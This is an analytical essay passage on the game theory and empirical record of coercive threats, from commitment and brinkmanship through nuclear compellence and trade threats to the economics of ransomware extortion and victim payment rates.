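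### Making it expensive to back down

A threatener can also stay free to back down but make backing down worse for itself. In the blackmail lecture, Ellsberg listed "putting up forfeits" among the main techniques. Suppose the threatener deposits 6 units with an outsider, who will keep them if it fails to attack after a refusal. Backing down would now leave it with 34 units and attacking with 35, so it would attack. The outsider must be willing to keep the deposit even though both sides would prefer that it be returned. Schelling found it remarkable that people and states have no simple, universal way of making such commitments.

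Reputation can also make a threat believable, without an outsider. If a threatener backs down once, later targets may not believe it. A threatener that hopes to collect 12.5 units from each of ten later targets benefits from spending 5 on an attack now if the attack makes each of them more than four percentage points more likely to pay. This works only if the threatener cares enough about the future, expects to keep making threats for a long time, and can carry its reputation from one dispute to the next. Slantchev considers all three conditions difficult to meet.

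Backward induction can also undermine reputation. If everyone knows there will be exactly ten targets, the tenth has no reason to pay, because the threatener will have nobody left to impress. Attacking the ninth therefore wouldn't make the tenth pay, so the ninth doesn't pay either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier target. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, likewise find that a blackmailer who would lose by doing the harm, and can do it only a fixed number of times, collects nothing. Reputation works only if the threats have no known end or targets are unsure what the threatener is like.

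A threatener with only one target can sometimes create a series of encounters by dividing the threat. Schelling's example is a government that gives foreign aid. The recipient may not believe that the donor would end all aid over a small misuse of funds, since that cutoff would hurt both. A small cut for each misuse is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it, it will learn from the first few cuts to expect the rest.

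### Leaving the outcome to chance

A threatener can reduce the probability of a harm that can't be divided into smaller ones. Schelling pointed out that it can commit itself to a chance of attacking, and that it may prefer this to committing to a certain attack. Unlike a promise, a threat burdens its maker when it fails rather than when it succeeds, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to its size. The target may not hear the threat, be unable to comply, or care about different things than the threatener supposed.

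In the running example, a threatener that commits to attacking with certainty if the target refuses comes out ahead on average only if fewer than five in seven targets would refuse whatever it threatened. Committing to a chance of attack just above 42% works equally well on the targets who respond to threats, and the threatener loses less on average when a target refuses. This commitment is worth making as long as fewer than about six in seven targets would refuse regardless.

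That version still requires a commitment, because after a refusal the threatener would rather not take the gamble. Other risks don't require a final decision to do harm. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver would never choose to crash, but at that speed a crash may happen anyway. The driver also has to accept some danger before the hitchhiker has time to comply.

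Slantchev illustrates the idea with a modified game of chess. Whenever one player's knight and the other's queen have both crossed the middle of the board, a referee rolls a die, and on a six both players suffer a result worse than losing. Neither player would make the move that triggers the roll if this result were certain, but with a one-in-six chance, either might make it and wait for the other to retreat.

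If the threatener in the running example could create a one-in-six risk of its own attack, it would lose less than 1 unit on average each time it took that risk. The risk would be worth taking if the threatener saw more than an 8% chance that the restrained group would pay afterwards. Taking it three times would bring the total risk of attack to about 42%, which is the group's critical risk.

The advantage of threatening a risk of war, rather than certain war, can be small. In one of Slantchev's models, a defender doesn't know whether a challenger is tough enough to fight. If resisting a tough challenger means certain war, the defender resists only when it thinks the chance that the challenger is tough is below 80%. If the defender can choose a smaller risk of war, that threshold rises only to about 83%, because the risk must still be large enough to make a weak challenger back down.

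The strategy also requires a real possibility that events will get out of control. According to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, from a forum of security scholars, Schelling's idea assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. In *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a recent formal model, the danger comes from conventional fighting. Two states dispute something that neither would deliberately start a nuclear war over, but fighting for it with conventional weapons could lead to one.

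### The need for assurance

So far, paying has kept the restrained group safe. But a target also needs assurance, meaning confidence that complying will in fact spare it the harm. Suppose the threatener attacks with probability q even after receiving its money. On average, paying then costs 12.5 + 30q and refusing costs 30p, so the group does better to pay only when

p − q > x/H

If a target that pays still faces a 20% chance of attack, paying makes sense only if the chance of attack after a refusal exceeds about 62%. If the chance of attack after paying is above 58%, paying doesn't make sense even when refusing would make an attack certain.

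*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) argues that many scholars overlook the need to assure targets that they won't be punished if they comply, because they assume this assurance comes automatically. On this account, even a severe and highly credible threat can fail because the target expects to suffer whatever it does. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* makes the stronger claim that assurance becomes less credible as threats become more credible, and illustrates it with efforts to stop nuclear programs in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021) examines the same tension in the behavior of powerful states.

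Suppose the threatener in the running example puts its weapon under the command of officers who hate the restrained group. This might raise the chance of attack after a refusal from 50% to 90%, but also raise the chance after a payment from 5% to 55%. Paying would then reduce the chance of attack by 35 percentage points instead of 45, and a group that would have paid before would now refuse.

A threatener may sincerely want to give assurance but have no way to do it. Schelling described a similar problem in which a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, but the prisoner can't convincingly promise to keep quiet. One of Schelling's suggestions was that the prisoner confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each has a hold over the other.

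### Why one payment leads to another

A threatener that spares the target today still has its weapon and may come back tomorrow. Schwarz and Sonin studied this problem in a model of two countries, neither of which can commit to its future actions. At every moment, the weaker country chooses how much to pay and the potential aggressor chooses whether to start a war.

Schwarz and Sonin begin by generalizing Shavell and Spier's results, including the finding that a stream of payments may deter an aggressor that would gain from war. Suppose war would be worth 10 units to the aggressor. A single payment of 10 would not buy peace, because the aggressor could take the money and still gain 10 by attacking. But if it values next year's income about 10% less than this year's, a payment of 1 unit every year is also worth about 10. At any date, the remaining payments are worth as much to it as a war.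 The weaker country has a reason to keep paying if it would lose more than 10 in a war. Schwarz and Sonin say that a number of medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbors with annual payments.

The payments may make the aggressor stronger and so increase what it could gain by fighting. Schwarz and Sonin show that if both countries value every unit equally, the payments can rise toward a limit and still keep the peace. But if each further loss hurts the weaker country more than the last, it may prefer to fight at once, while the aggressor is still relatively weak.

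### Repeated small risks

In this basic version of the model, the aggressor collects nothing if war would hurt it too. Schwarz and Sonin's main result is that this can change completely if the aggressor can take a visible action that might, but probably won't, start a war.

In the running example, suppose the losses of 30 and 5 units are spread over many years, and the threatener can take an action with a one-in-six chance of leading to an attack. The restrained group makes regular payments worth almost 30 units in total. If it misses a payment, the threatener takes the risky action repeatedly until the payments resume. If the threatener ever fails to respond to a missed payment, the group concludes that it will never act and permanently stops paying.

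After a missed payment, the threatener can do nothing and receive nothing more, or it can accept a one-in-six chance of losing 5 units for a five-in-six chance of keeping an income worth almost 30. It takes the risk, and the group pays because it knows that if it never does, the repeated risks will almost certainly end in an attack. A threat of certain attack wouldn't be believable, because carrying it out would leave the threatener with no future income to protect.

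Schwarz and Sonin illustrate this with the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. D'Eon threatened to publish the letters to get money and permission to stay in England. The French court dismissed the threat because publishing them would have made d'Eon hated in both countries. D'Eon then published a pamphlet containing a few short extracts and vague hints. Each hint risked prompting the English to steal the rest of the letters. The court gave in and paid d'Eon an allowance.

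In the model, brinkmanship can earn the threatener almost everything the target stands to lose, but the same game also has an equilibrium with no payments. In other equilibria, the target sometimes withholds payment, the threatener responds with a dangerous act, and the payments resume. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that this last pattern might describe IRA violence and British concessions. In the repeated bargaining model of *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025), proposers who like risk engage in brinkmanship, but it is likely to fail.

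### Bluff, error and anger

Backward induction assumes that both sides know how much an attack would hurt them and that neither acts against its own interests. Real threateners bluff, misjudge the other side and lose their tempers, which weakens the conclusion that targets should ignore threats that would hurt the threatener to carry out. If the restrained group sees a 10% chance that the threatener would attack out of anger, it is better off meeting any demand below 3 units. A calm threatener can collect the same amount if the group can't tell that it is calm. But a bluffer who demands 12.5 units will succeed only if the group thinks the chance of an attack is above 42%, and the threat itself does little to persuade the group because a bluffer can say the same words as someone who means them.

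Some threateners therefore try to look irrational. Schelling thought people who really are vengeful would find it easiest to feign a desire for revenge. President Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that it would help if the Soviets and North Vietnamese thought he was "out of control" and might use nuclear weapons. Slantchev judged that this didn't work.

Emotion can also supply some of the uncertainty that Schelling's theory needs. Pauly and a co-author argue that a risk of catastrophe can remain even when leaders keep control of their nuclear weapons. They identify three mechanisms: accidents, leaders' control over themselves, and their control over others. A leader under pressure might choose an attack they would have rejected when calm.

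However, anger gives the target little assurance that paying will prevent an attack. Suppose the restrained group believes that the threatener would attack 60% of the time after a refusal and 30% of the time after a payment. The group should then pay at most 9 units, so it should refuse a demand for 12.5. If the threatener would still attack 60% of the time after a refusal but never after a payment, the group should be willing to pay up to 18.

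## How often have states gained by threats alone?

In theory, a threat might gain anything from nothing to almost everything the target stands to lose. The history of threats between states offers a partial check, but scholars have mostly studied deterrence. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) found 152 security articles published between 1960 and 2006 with "deterrence" in the title, but only four with "compellence". Sechser's dataset was meant to help fill that gap.

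Sechser's dataset consists of cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened military force if it didn't. He found 210 between November 1918 and 2001, or about two and a half a year. More than half involved territory, and almost half involved policies such as tariffs or the treatment of an ethnic group (one threat could back several demands). Only 15 included a demand for reparations, so few of the cases involved extorting money.

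Sechser handled the disputed baseline by counting only threats that demanded a material change. For example, he counted the Cuban missile crisis as an American threat to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles. He listed no matching Soviet threat, because the Soviets demanded nothing and hoped to finish the missile sites before anyone noticed. He also left out threats between states already at war, threats against rebels and terrorists, and warnings by a state that had already seized what it wanted. He kept probable bluffs because they can often be identified only in hindsight.

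Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41%. Sechser counted a threat as a failure if the target rejected it, even if the target then lost what was demanded in a war. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, so the threat against it counts as a failure even though the American-led coalition later drove the Iraqi army out.

Some of the 87 targets gave in only after the challenger had used some force. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, applied a stricter test, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Just over 30% of threats succeeded by this test, or fewer than one a year worldwide.

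### Why strong states often fail

Sechser's figures for full compliance show a strange pattern.

| Cases | Number | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18% |
| All other cases | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger mobilized troops or made another show of force | 162 | 50% |
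| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

The last two rows are consistent with the idea that visible preparations make a threat more credible. They may also appear because states don't bother to mobilize for threats they don't mean. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a thesis based on more than 124,000 archival documents about American threats since 1970, challenges the usual view of costly signals.

The first four rows are harder to explain, because a stronger challenger ought to be more frightening. One explanation is that targets fear further demands. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a target damages its reputation by giving in, and that the challenger can compensate for this by asking for less or offering something in return. Powerful challengers tend to underestimate how much compensation the target needs.

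The main example is Finland in 1939, when Stalin demanded a naval base, islands and a new border to protect Leningrad from a German attack. The threat failed to persuade Finland, and the Soviet Union invaded. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* gives a second explanation, which is that strong states ask for more. In a simplified version of the model, applied to the running example, the threatener thinks there is a 50% chance that the restrained group has secret shelters. An attack would destroy 30 units if the group has no shelters and 10 if it does. The threatener can demand just under 10 units, which the group will hand over in either case, or just under 30, which it will refuse if it has shelters. If the group refuses, the threatener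 attacks.

If attacking costs the threatener 5 units, the larger demand earns about 12.5 units on average, so the threatener makes it and fails half the time. If attacking costs 20 units, the larger demand earns only about 5 on average, and the threatener does better to take the safe 10. The threatener with less to fear from a conflict therefore has the lower success rate and the higher income. (In Sechser's full model, war also gives the challenger a chance of seizing what it asked for.)

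In the same model, targets will pay less if they expect later demands. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the threatener will return with an equally dangerous threat. A group without shelters would then pay at most about 20 units the first time. If it refuses, it loses 30, but the threatener takes it for a group with shelters and asks for 10 next time instead of 30. A threatener that could credibly promise not to return could collect more the first time.

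The table alone doesn't establish either explanation. Sechser describes the figures as simple associations that need more rigorous tests, and weaker states may have made threats only when their prospects were unusually good. The dataset also doesn't measure how much each demand was worth, so it can't confirm or refute a prediction such as Nash's transfer of 12.5 units. A state whose threats fail more often than its rivals' might still be gaining more.

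### The dispute over nuclear coercion

Nuclear weapons are most like the weapon in the running example, since they are much better at destroying things than at capturing them. Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way.

Sechser and Fuhrmann used the compellent threats dataset, counting each challenger separately when several states made a threat together. By their strict definition of success, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and other challengers 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%, compared with 33% in all other cases. After they adjusted for conventional military strength, the importance of the issue, past conflicts and shows of force, nuclear weapons lowered the predicted chance of success from 41% to 29%, but this difference was not statistically significant. They also found no advantage when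 they measured the size of arsenals or defined success more loosely.

Their explanation is that nuclear threats made to win concessions are rarely credible. A nuclear attack could ruin the disputed territory and would bring severe diplomatic and economic penalties, and challengers are rarely fighting for survival. American nuclear weapons did not persuade Iran to release the embassy hostages in 1979 or Afghanistan to hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001. In the terms used earlier, H is enormous but p is tiny, so the target has little reason to comply.

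Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached the opposite conclusion. He used the International Crisis Behavior dataset to compare which state won each crisis, and found that states with a nuclear advantage over their opponents were more likely to win. He argues that a state with the larger arsenal expects to lose less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, used the same dataset for 1945 to 2000. They found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against non-nuclear ones, and that crises between the two tended to be shorter than crises in which neither side had the bomb.

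The two camps count different things. According to an analysis that Sechser and Fuhrmann cite, about 85% of the observations in the crisis dataset contain no coercive threat. One is the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo, which the dataset lists as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because the Soviet Union had denounced the operation. Many studies also treat the 1991 Gulf War as a crisis victory for the United States, although the threat before the war had failed. A state can win a crisis by fighting or by keeping what it already had, and neither shows whether it could have gained something new with a threat.

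In a blog debate, Kroenig (2013) replied that the newer dataset was flawed. Some of its results suggested that military weakness helps a state coerce others, which he took as evidence of biased coding. He also complained that Sechser and Fuhrmann had ignored decades of work on brinkmanship, which explains how a threat can work even if nobody would deliberately carry it out.

One way to test the second complaint is to check whether nuclear states take more risks. In *Standoffs*, nuclear challengers made shows of force 78% of the time and others 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the crises in which nuclear-armed challengers failed, only two involved significant nuclear brinkmanship, the China–Soviet Union crisis of 1969 and the India–Pakistan crisis of 2001–2002. Sechser's bargaining model shows how stronger states could fail more often, so the odd results need not come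 from mistakes in the coding.

That model also creates a difficulty for Sechser and Fuhrmann, because if nuclear states demand more, they could gain more from their threats even with the same success rate as other states. They found that 51% of demands by nuclear challengers concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of demands by other challengers. This makes it less likely that nuclear states failed because they picked harder issues, but it doesn't show how much they demanded, since a demand for a village and a demand for a province both count as territorial.

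Most later work disputes a nuclear advantage. Higgins found in *Survivability Not Superiority* that Kroenig's result disappears under reasonable changes to the coding and the statistical model. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* describes a separate re-analysis by Logan, who found little sign that the nuclear balance affected either crises or compellent threats. Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* that the case for superiority confuses deterrence with compellence.

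Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. They expect a large advantage to help when the two sides had not taken it into account before the crisis. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, are not surprised that findings contradict each other, because nuclear crises work in different ways and the results depend on which ones a researcher includes.

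### Threats that leave no record

All these studies begin with observed disputes. A very effective threat might never produce a dispute, because a weak state that knows what its neighbor could do may give in before the neighbor asks. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1956 that the Soviet nuclear arsenal had made overt threats unnecessary, since everyone would take the arsenal into account anyway.

Imagine a powerful state wants something from 100 others. Sixty give it up without being asked. The powerful state threatens the other 40, and 14 comply. A historian who counted explicit threats would report a success rate of 35%, even though the powerful state got what it wanted from 74 of the 100. The 40 it threatened were the most stubborn, so their behavior is a poor guide to how the other 60 would have responded to a threat.

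The political scientist James Fearon showed that this kind of selection can reverse the apparent effect of a cause. A firm alliance should discourage attacks on the weaker ally. But a state that challenges a firmly protected country is likely to be unusually determined, so among the crises that occur, alliances may be correlated with failed deterrence. Similarly, a visibly strong challenger may need to make explicit threats only against targets that have already decided to resist.

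Sechser excluded implicit demands because a target might fail to comply with one by misunderstanding it. He thinks this exclusion matters less for studying compellence than for studying deterrence, because it is hard to demand a specific action by hinting. That seems right for a demand to hand over a particular island, but it is less convincing for a general habit of deference, such as a small country choosing trade policies that it knows its neighbor will like.

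Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for selection with a model that estimates both whether a state will make a threat and whether the threat will succeed. They found no nuclear advantage. The model can adjust the success rate of recorded threats, but it can't count unrecorded concessions or estimate their value. The 30% figure is therefore an estimate for explicit military threats, and the total transfer of influence between states could be considerably larger.

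Small countries also make quiet concessions to large ones because they want trade or protection, or because they agree with them, so a quiet concession alone does not show that coercion worked. Without evidence of what a government feared, silent coercion could explain almost any friendly act by a weaker state.

### Threats to cut off trade

Economic threats are easier for powerful states to use because they can be small and are usually reversible. The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger modeled such threats in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2023). In the model, a dominant state asks foreign firms and governments to do things that help it but hurt them. If they refuse, they lose access to goods, loans or markets that the dominant state controls.

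The dominant state gains power by linking relationships that would otherwise be separate. Suppose a country would lose 3 units if it lost access to a payment system and another 2 if it lost an export market. By threatening both at once, the dominant state can demand concessions worth up to 5 units to the country, even if they have nothing to do with payments or exports. It demands the most the country will accept. In equilibrium, the country complies and keeps its access to both, so trade statistics would show an uninterrupted relationship even though the country is worse off than it would be without the threat.

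*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, considers how target countries can prepare. A country can protect itself by using other suppliers, but it gives up some of the benefits of trade. If many countries do this without coordinating, they can break up the world economy more than is good for them. The paper also finds that a state's power rises disproportionately as it approaches complete control of a sector, so a modest alternative supply can remove much of the danger.

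A competing power can provide that alternative. If a rival offers a replacement payment system that is only 1 unit worse, the country loses 1 unit instead of 3 when it is cut off from the original, and the most it would give up under the combined threat falls from 5 to 3. But once the country relies on the rival's system, the rival may be able to threaten it too. If both powers demand exclusive loyalty, the country could lose something whichever it chooses.

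A dispute between the United States and Colombia in January 2025 shows how such a threat can work. Colombia had refused to let two American military planes carrying deportees land. President Trump announced a 25% tariff on all Colombian goods, rising to 50% after a week, as well as visa restrictions and other sanctions. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, at first responded with tariffs of his own.

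By the end of the same day, January 26, the White House had issued a statement that Colombia had agreed to all of Trump's terms, including the unrestricted return of deportees on military aircraft. The tariffs and financial sanctions, which officials had already drafted, would remain unsigned unless Colombia broke the agreement. The United States never imposed the threatened tariff. (Colombia did face a 10% tariff from April 2025, but so did most other countries.)

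This was not quite a gain from threats alone, because the State Department had already imposed visa sanctions, and the White House said that these and stricter customs inspections would continue until the first planeload of deportees had returned. The concession was also smaller than it might seem from the White House statement. Colombia had accepted deportation flights before and objected mainly to the use of military planes and the treatment of the passengers. After the deal, it sent its own air force planes to collect the first deportees, and its government emphasized that the passengers would travel in dignified conditions.

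Still, Colombia changed its position within a day, and the United States avoided the higher coffee and flower prices that a 50% tariff would probably have caused. It also kept the unsigned orders, so it could make the same threat again.

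## How does ransomware turn threats into income?

Ransomware gangs make thousands of threats a year, each with a price attached, whereas threats between governments are rare and their gains are hard to value. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files, making them unreadable without a secret key. The attackers then demand money for the key, usually in cryptocurrency. Many gangs also steal copies of the files and threaten to publish them, and some do this without encrypting anything.

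### Locked files and stolen files

Encryption does much of its harm before the demand arrives. A factory whose computers stop working may have to shut at once, and it loses money for as long as the negotiations last. This kind of ransomware only partly fits the idea of a threat that works without an attack, because the attackers have already done harm and are threatening to prolong it by withholding the key. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) adds that the files become worth less to the victim as its losses mount, so delay also hurts the attackers.

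The threat to keep the key is easy to believe because, unlike Alice's button, it has an execution cost close to zero.

Data theft fits the idea of an unexecuted threat better, because the thief has not yet published the data and decides whether to. If the victim pays and the thief keeps quiet, outsiders may never hear of the theft. Some of the harm still comes before any publication, because the theft itself may require a company to notify customers and regulators and may expose it to lawsuits.

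The two threats also differ in assurance. Someone who buys a key soon finds out whether it works. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security company's survey of 2,158 organizations that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year, only 2% of those with encrypted data got none of it back. (Two-thirds used backups and almost half paid, with some doing both.)

A victim who pays a ransomware gang to delete stolen data may never learn whether it did. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they discovered that it had kept data it had promised to delete. According to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, a report from Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims, many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have a strong financial reason to keep its word. That reason was weaker than they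 thought, because a gang can secretly keep a copy of the data for years, whereas a decryption key that fails damages its reputation within days.

More such cases have followed. In June 2026 a gang stole customer records through Klue, a software supplier. Someone reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a second gang turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data. Later that year, leaked chats from a gang called Silent Ransom Group identified several victims that had paid to keep their cases private, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Fadilpašić's *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back* (2026) reports that paying can also bring the same attackers back for more.

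Victims seem to have noticed this. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows the gang CL0P through a series of campaigns. In each, CL0P stole data from many companies at once by exploiting a flaw in software they all used. It encrypted nothing, so it could only threaten to publish the data.

| CL0P campaign | Year | Estimated share of victims that paid |
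|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | almost 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | almost 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | about 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | none that Coveware recorded |

The data in the Cleo campaign was not very sensitive, which may explain the last row. But the response to a fifth campaign, in 2025, was among the weakest to any of CL0P's campaigns, even though the conditions should have favored the gang. The data was often sensitive, and most victims couldn't work out what had been taken. Coveware's explanation is that companies have learned how little they gain by paying for silence. Suppose a company would lose $1 million if its data came out, but $700,000 of that is legal and notification costs that it will face anyway. Paying for silence is then worth at most $300,000, or $180,000 if there is a 40% chance that the data will leak after a payment.

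When a criminal promises to delete stolen files in exchange for a ransom, no program can confirm that every copy is gone. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) describes an unusual case where the attacker can solve this problem. Validators put up a deposit to help run the Ethereum blockchain, and someone who steals a validator's key can threaten that deposit. The victim can pay the ransom into a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, and so be confident that paying will prevent a larger loss.

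### Setting the price

Reinhard Selten modeled kidnapping as a game. The kidnapper names a ransom, the other side makes an offer, and the kidnapper either accepts it or kills the hostage. A kidnapper who cared only about the money from this one kidnapping would accept any offer, since killing the hostage brings in nothing. Selten therefore assumed that the kidnapper might react violently, and that this becomes more likely as the offer falls further below the demand.

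Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, adapted this game to ransomware. In their version, a victim that offers less than the demand gets the key with a probability of (offer ÷ demand)^a, where *a* measures the attacker's aggression. The most that the victim should pay is

*a*/(1 + *a*) × chance that the key works × value of the files to the victim

Suppose the files are worth $1 million, the key works 80% of the time and *a* is 4. The victim should pay in full any demand up to four-fifths of $800,000, or $640,000. If the demand is larger, the victim should still offer $640,000 and risk the attacker refusing it.

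This formula covers much of the range that bargaining theory allows. When *a* is 1, the victim pays half the key's value to it, which is also Nash's answer when the threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat. As *a* grows, the payment approaches the key's full value, as it does when the threatener can commit to a final demand.

An attacker who knew what the files were worth would demand $640,000, and nobody would haggle. But the attacker has to guess, using public accounts and any financial documents it finds on the victim's network. If it guesses $800,000, it demands $512,000 and loses $128,000 of possible income. If it guesses $1.25 million, it demands $800,000. The victim offers $640,000, and the attacker accepts only about 41% of the time, so it collects about $262,000 on average and loses almost three times as much as it would with the lower guess.

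Gangs negotiate because a gang that rejected every offer below its demand would get nothing from victims whose files it had overvalued. With the illustrative costs that Ryan and colleagues use, the most profitable attacker is fairly aggressive (*a* = 4.68) and keeps about 30% of the files' value after expenses.

The attacker also needs a record of handing over keys that work, since victims pay less for a key that might not. In the same calculation, though, the attacker profits most from a key that works about 82% of the time, because making the software more reliable would cost more than it would bring in.

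Some criminals never intend to send a decryption key. Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, model a victim that can't tell these fake gangs from genuine ones. If the victim thinks 70% of gangs are genuine and has no other way to recover its files, it should pay up to 70% of the files' value. The fake gangs collect the same payment without sending a key, and Fang and colleagues conclude that they may be more common than people expect.

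Ransom demands look like estimates of what a victim can afford, with some large errors. Sophos found a median demand of $140,000 for organizations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. But organizations with revenue of $250 million to $500 million faced a median demand of $1.4 million, more than twice that of the next larger group. Among organizations that disclosed both the demand and the payment, the median payment was 90% of the demand. About half paid less than the demand, 30% paid the exact amount, and 18% paid more.

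### When an attack is worth making

Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, describes ransomware from the attacker's side as a lottery that anyone can enter as often as they like. Entering makes sense as long as

payment rate × average payment > cost per attack

A ransomware gang spends most of its money getting into a position to make the threat rather than carrying it out, and it spends that money whether or not the victim pays.

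Galinkin estimated that an attack cost $4,200: $3,000 for the ransomware, $400 for access to victims' computers and $800 for a program to install the ransomware. At the time, about 54% of attacks encrypted data and 56% of those victims paid, so about 30% of attacks ended in a payment. At that rate, attacks were profitable if the average payment was above roughly $13,900. The actual average was between $170,000 and $312,000, depending on the source. The share of victims with encrypted data who paid would have had to fall to between 2.5% and 4.6% to make attacks unprofitable.

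The model leaves out arrests, and $4,200 is far too low a cost for an attack that takes skilled people weeks. Even a much higher cost would have left plenty of profit, though Galinkin expected criminals to move to other work well before their profits reached zero. Galinkin thought defenders had more control over the payment rate than over the other two quantities, and recommended off-site backups as the best way to lower it. A ban on payments would also target the payment rate. Insurance doesn't lower it, since the attacker still gets paid.

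### How many victims pay

In Coveware's series of payment rates, the longest available, the share of cases that ended in a payment fell from about 85% in 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025 (*Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet*, 2025). The rate rose briefly at times, but *Ransomware payments hit record low* (Paganini, 2025) describes the overall trend as a six-year decline. The rate reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026, when only 15% of victims of data theft alone paid. It rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment.

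Payment sizes have changed much more erratically. In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment Coveware reported was $1.88 million and the median was $150,000. A few law firms had paid Silent Ransom Group very large sums to protect their clients' secrets, which raised the average without changing what the typical victim paid. The next quarter, the average fell to about $1.03 million and the median rose to $400,000. The median is a better guide to what an ordinary victim pays, but Galinkin's condition depends on the average, because a gang can support itself with one huge payment even if many other victims refuse to pay.

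Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, measures ransomware gangs' total income. According to SANS, a security training organization, it collects the addresses of the criminals' digital wallets from ransom notes, dark-web posts and companies that help victims. It then adds up the money those wallets receive. Its report *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at about $820 million, 8% less than in 2024, while the number of victims claimed by gangs rose 50%.

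The 8% fall is probably not real. Chainalysis keeps finding wallets after it publishes its estimates, and its total for 2024 grew from $813 million to $892 million within a year. It expects the 2025 total to grow too, and to approach or exceed $900 million. The first estimates for the two years are nearly the same. TRM Labs, a rival tracing company, also found that payments held steady, at around $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

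The rates are harder to reconcile than the totals. The table's figures from GuidePoint, another security company that negotiates for victims, come from Hinton's (2026) report, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*.

| Source and period | Basis | Share that paid | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware, third quarter of 2025 | Cases it handled | 23% | Median $140,000 |
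| GuidePoint, third quarter of 2026 | 29 negotiations | 21% | Average $321,000 |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Payments on blockchains and victims claimed by gangs | 28% | Median $59,556 |
| Sophos, early 2026 | Survey of victims with encrypted data | 48% | Median $769,000 |

Sophos's rate is high partly because it leaves out the 44% of attacks that didn't encrypt anything. If those are included, about 27% of the organizations surveyed paid to recover data, which is close to Coveware's 23% but may be a coincidence. Coveware found encryption in nearly nine out of ten of its cases that quarter, so among victims with encrypted data, its clients must have paid far less often than the organizations Sophos surveyed. Coveware argues against routine payments, which may explain some of the difference.

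Chainalysis's payment rate depends on the gangs' own claims about whom they have attacked, some of which are false or repeated. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the rate as 79% for 2022, 72% for 2023, 64% for 2024 and 29% for 2025. Coveware's rate was already down to 28% in early 2024. Both sources show fewer victims paying, but they differ on when the decline happened. The surge in claims may partly explain why Chainalysis's rate fell by more than half in one year.

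All these companies sell products or services related to ransomware, so they benefit if customers think attacks are common. Coveware belongs to Veeam, whose website offers Umerley's *Cyber Extortion Economics Report Q2 2026* (2026) alongside its backup software and an extortion-response service. Advice to rely on backups and refuse to pay suits both products. Sophos ends its survey by recommending stronger defenses of the kinds it sells, and Chainalysis sells the kind of tracing used in its report. It is less clear whether the companies benefit more from a low payment rate, which makes their advice look good, or a high one, which makes the danger look greater. The fall in the rate is more believable than any single figure because it appears in client records, blockchain data and, to a lesser extent, a survey.

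### Fewer payments, more attacks

The number of ransomware victims has kept rising. Counts for the third quarter of 2026 range from 2,627 in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) to 2,830 in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026). GuidePoint's count of 2,760 was 75% higher than a year earlier, and all three counts were records.

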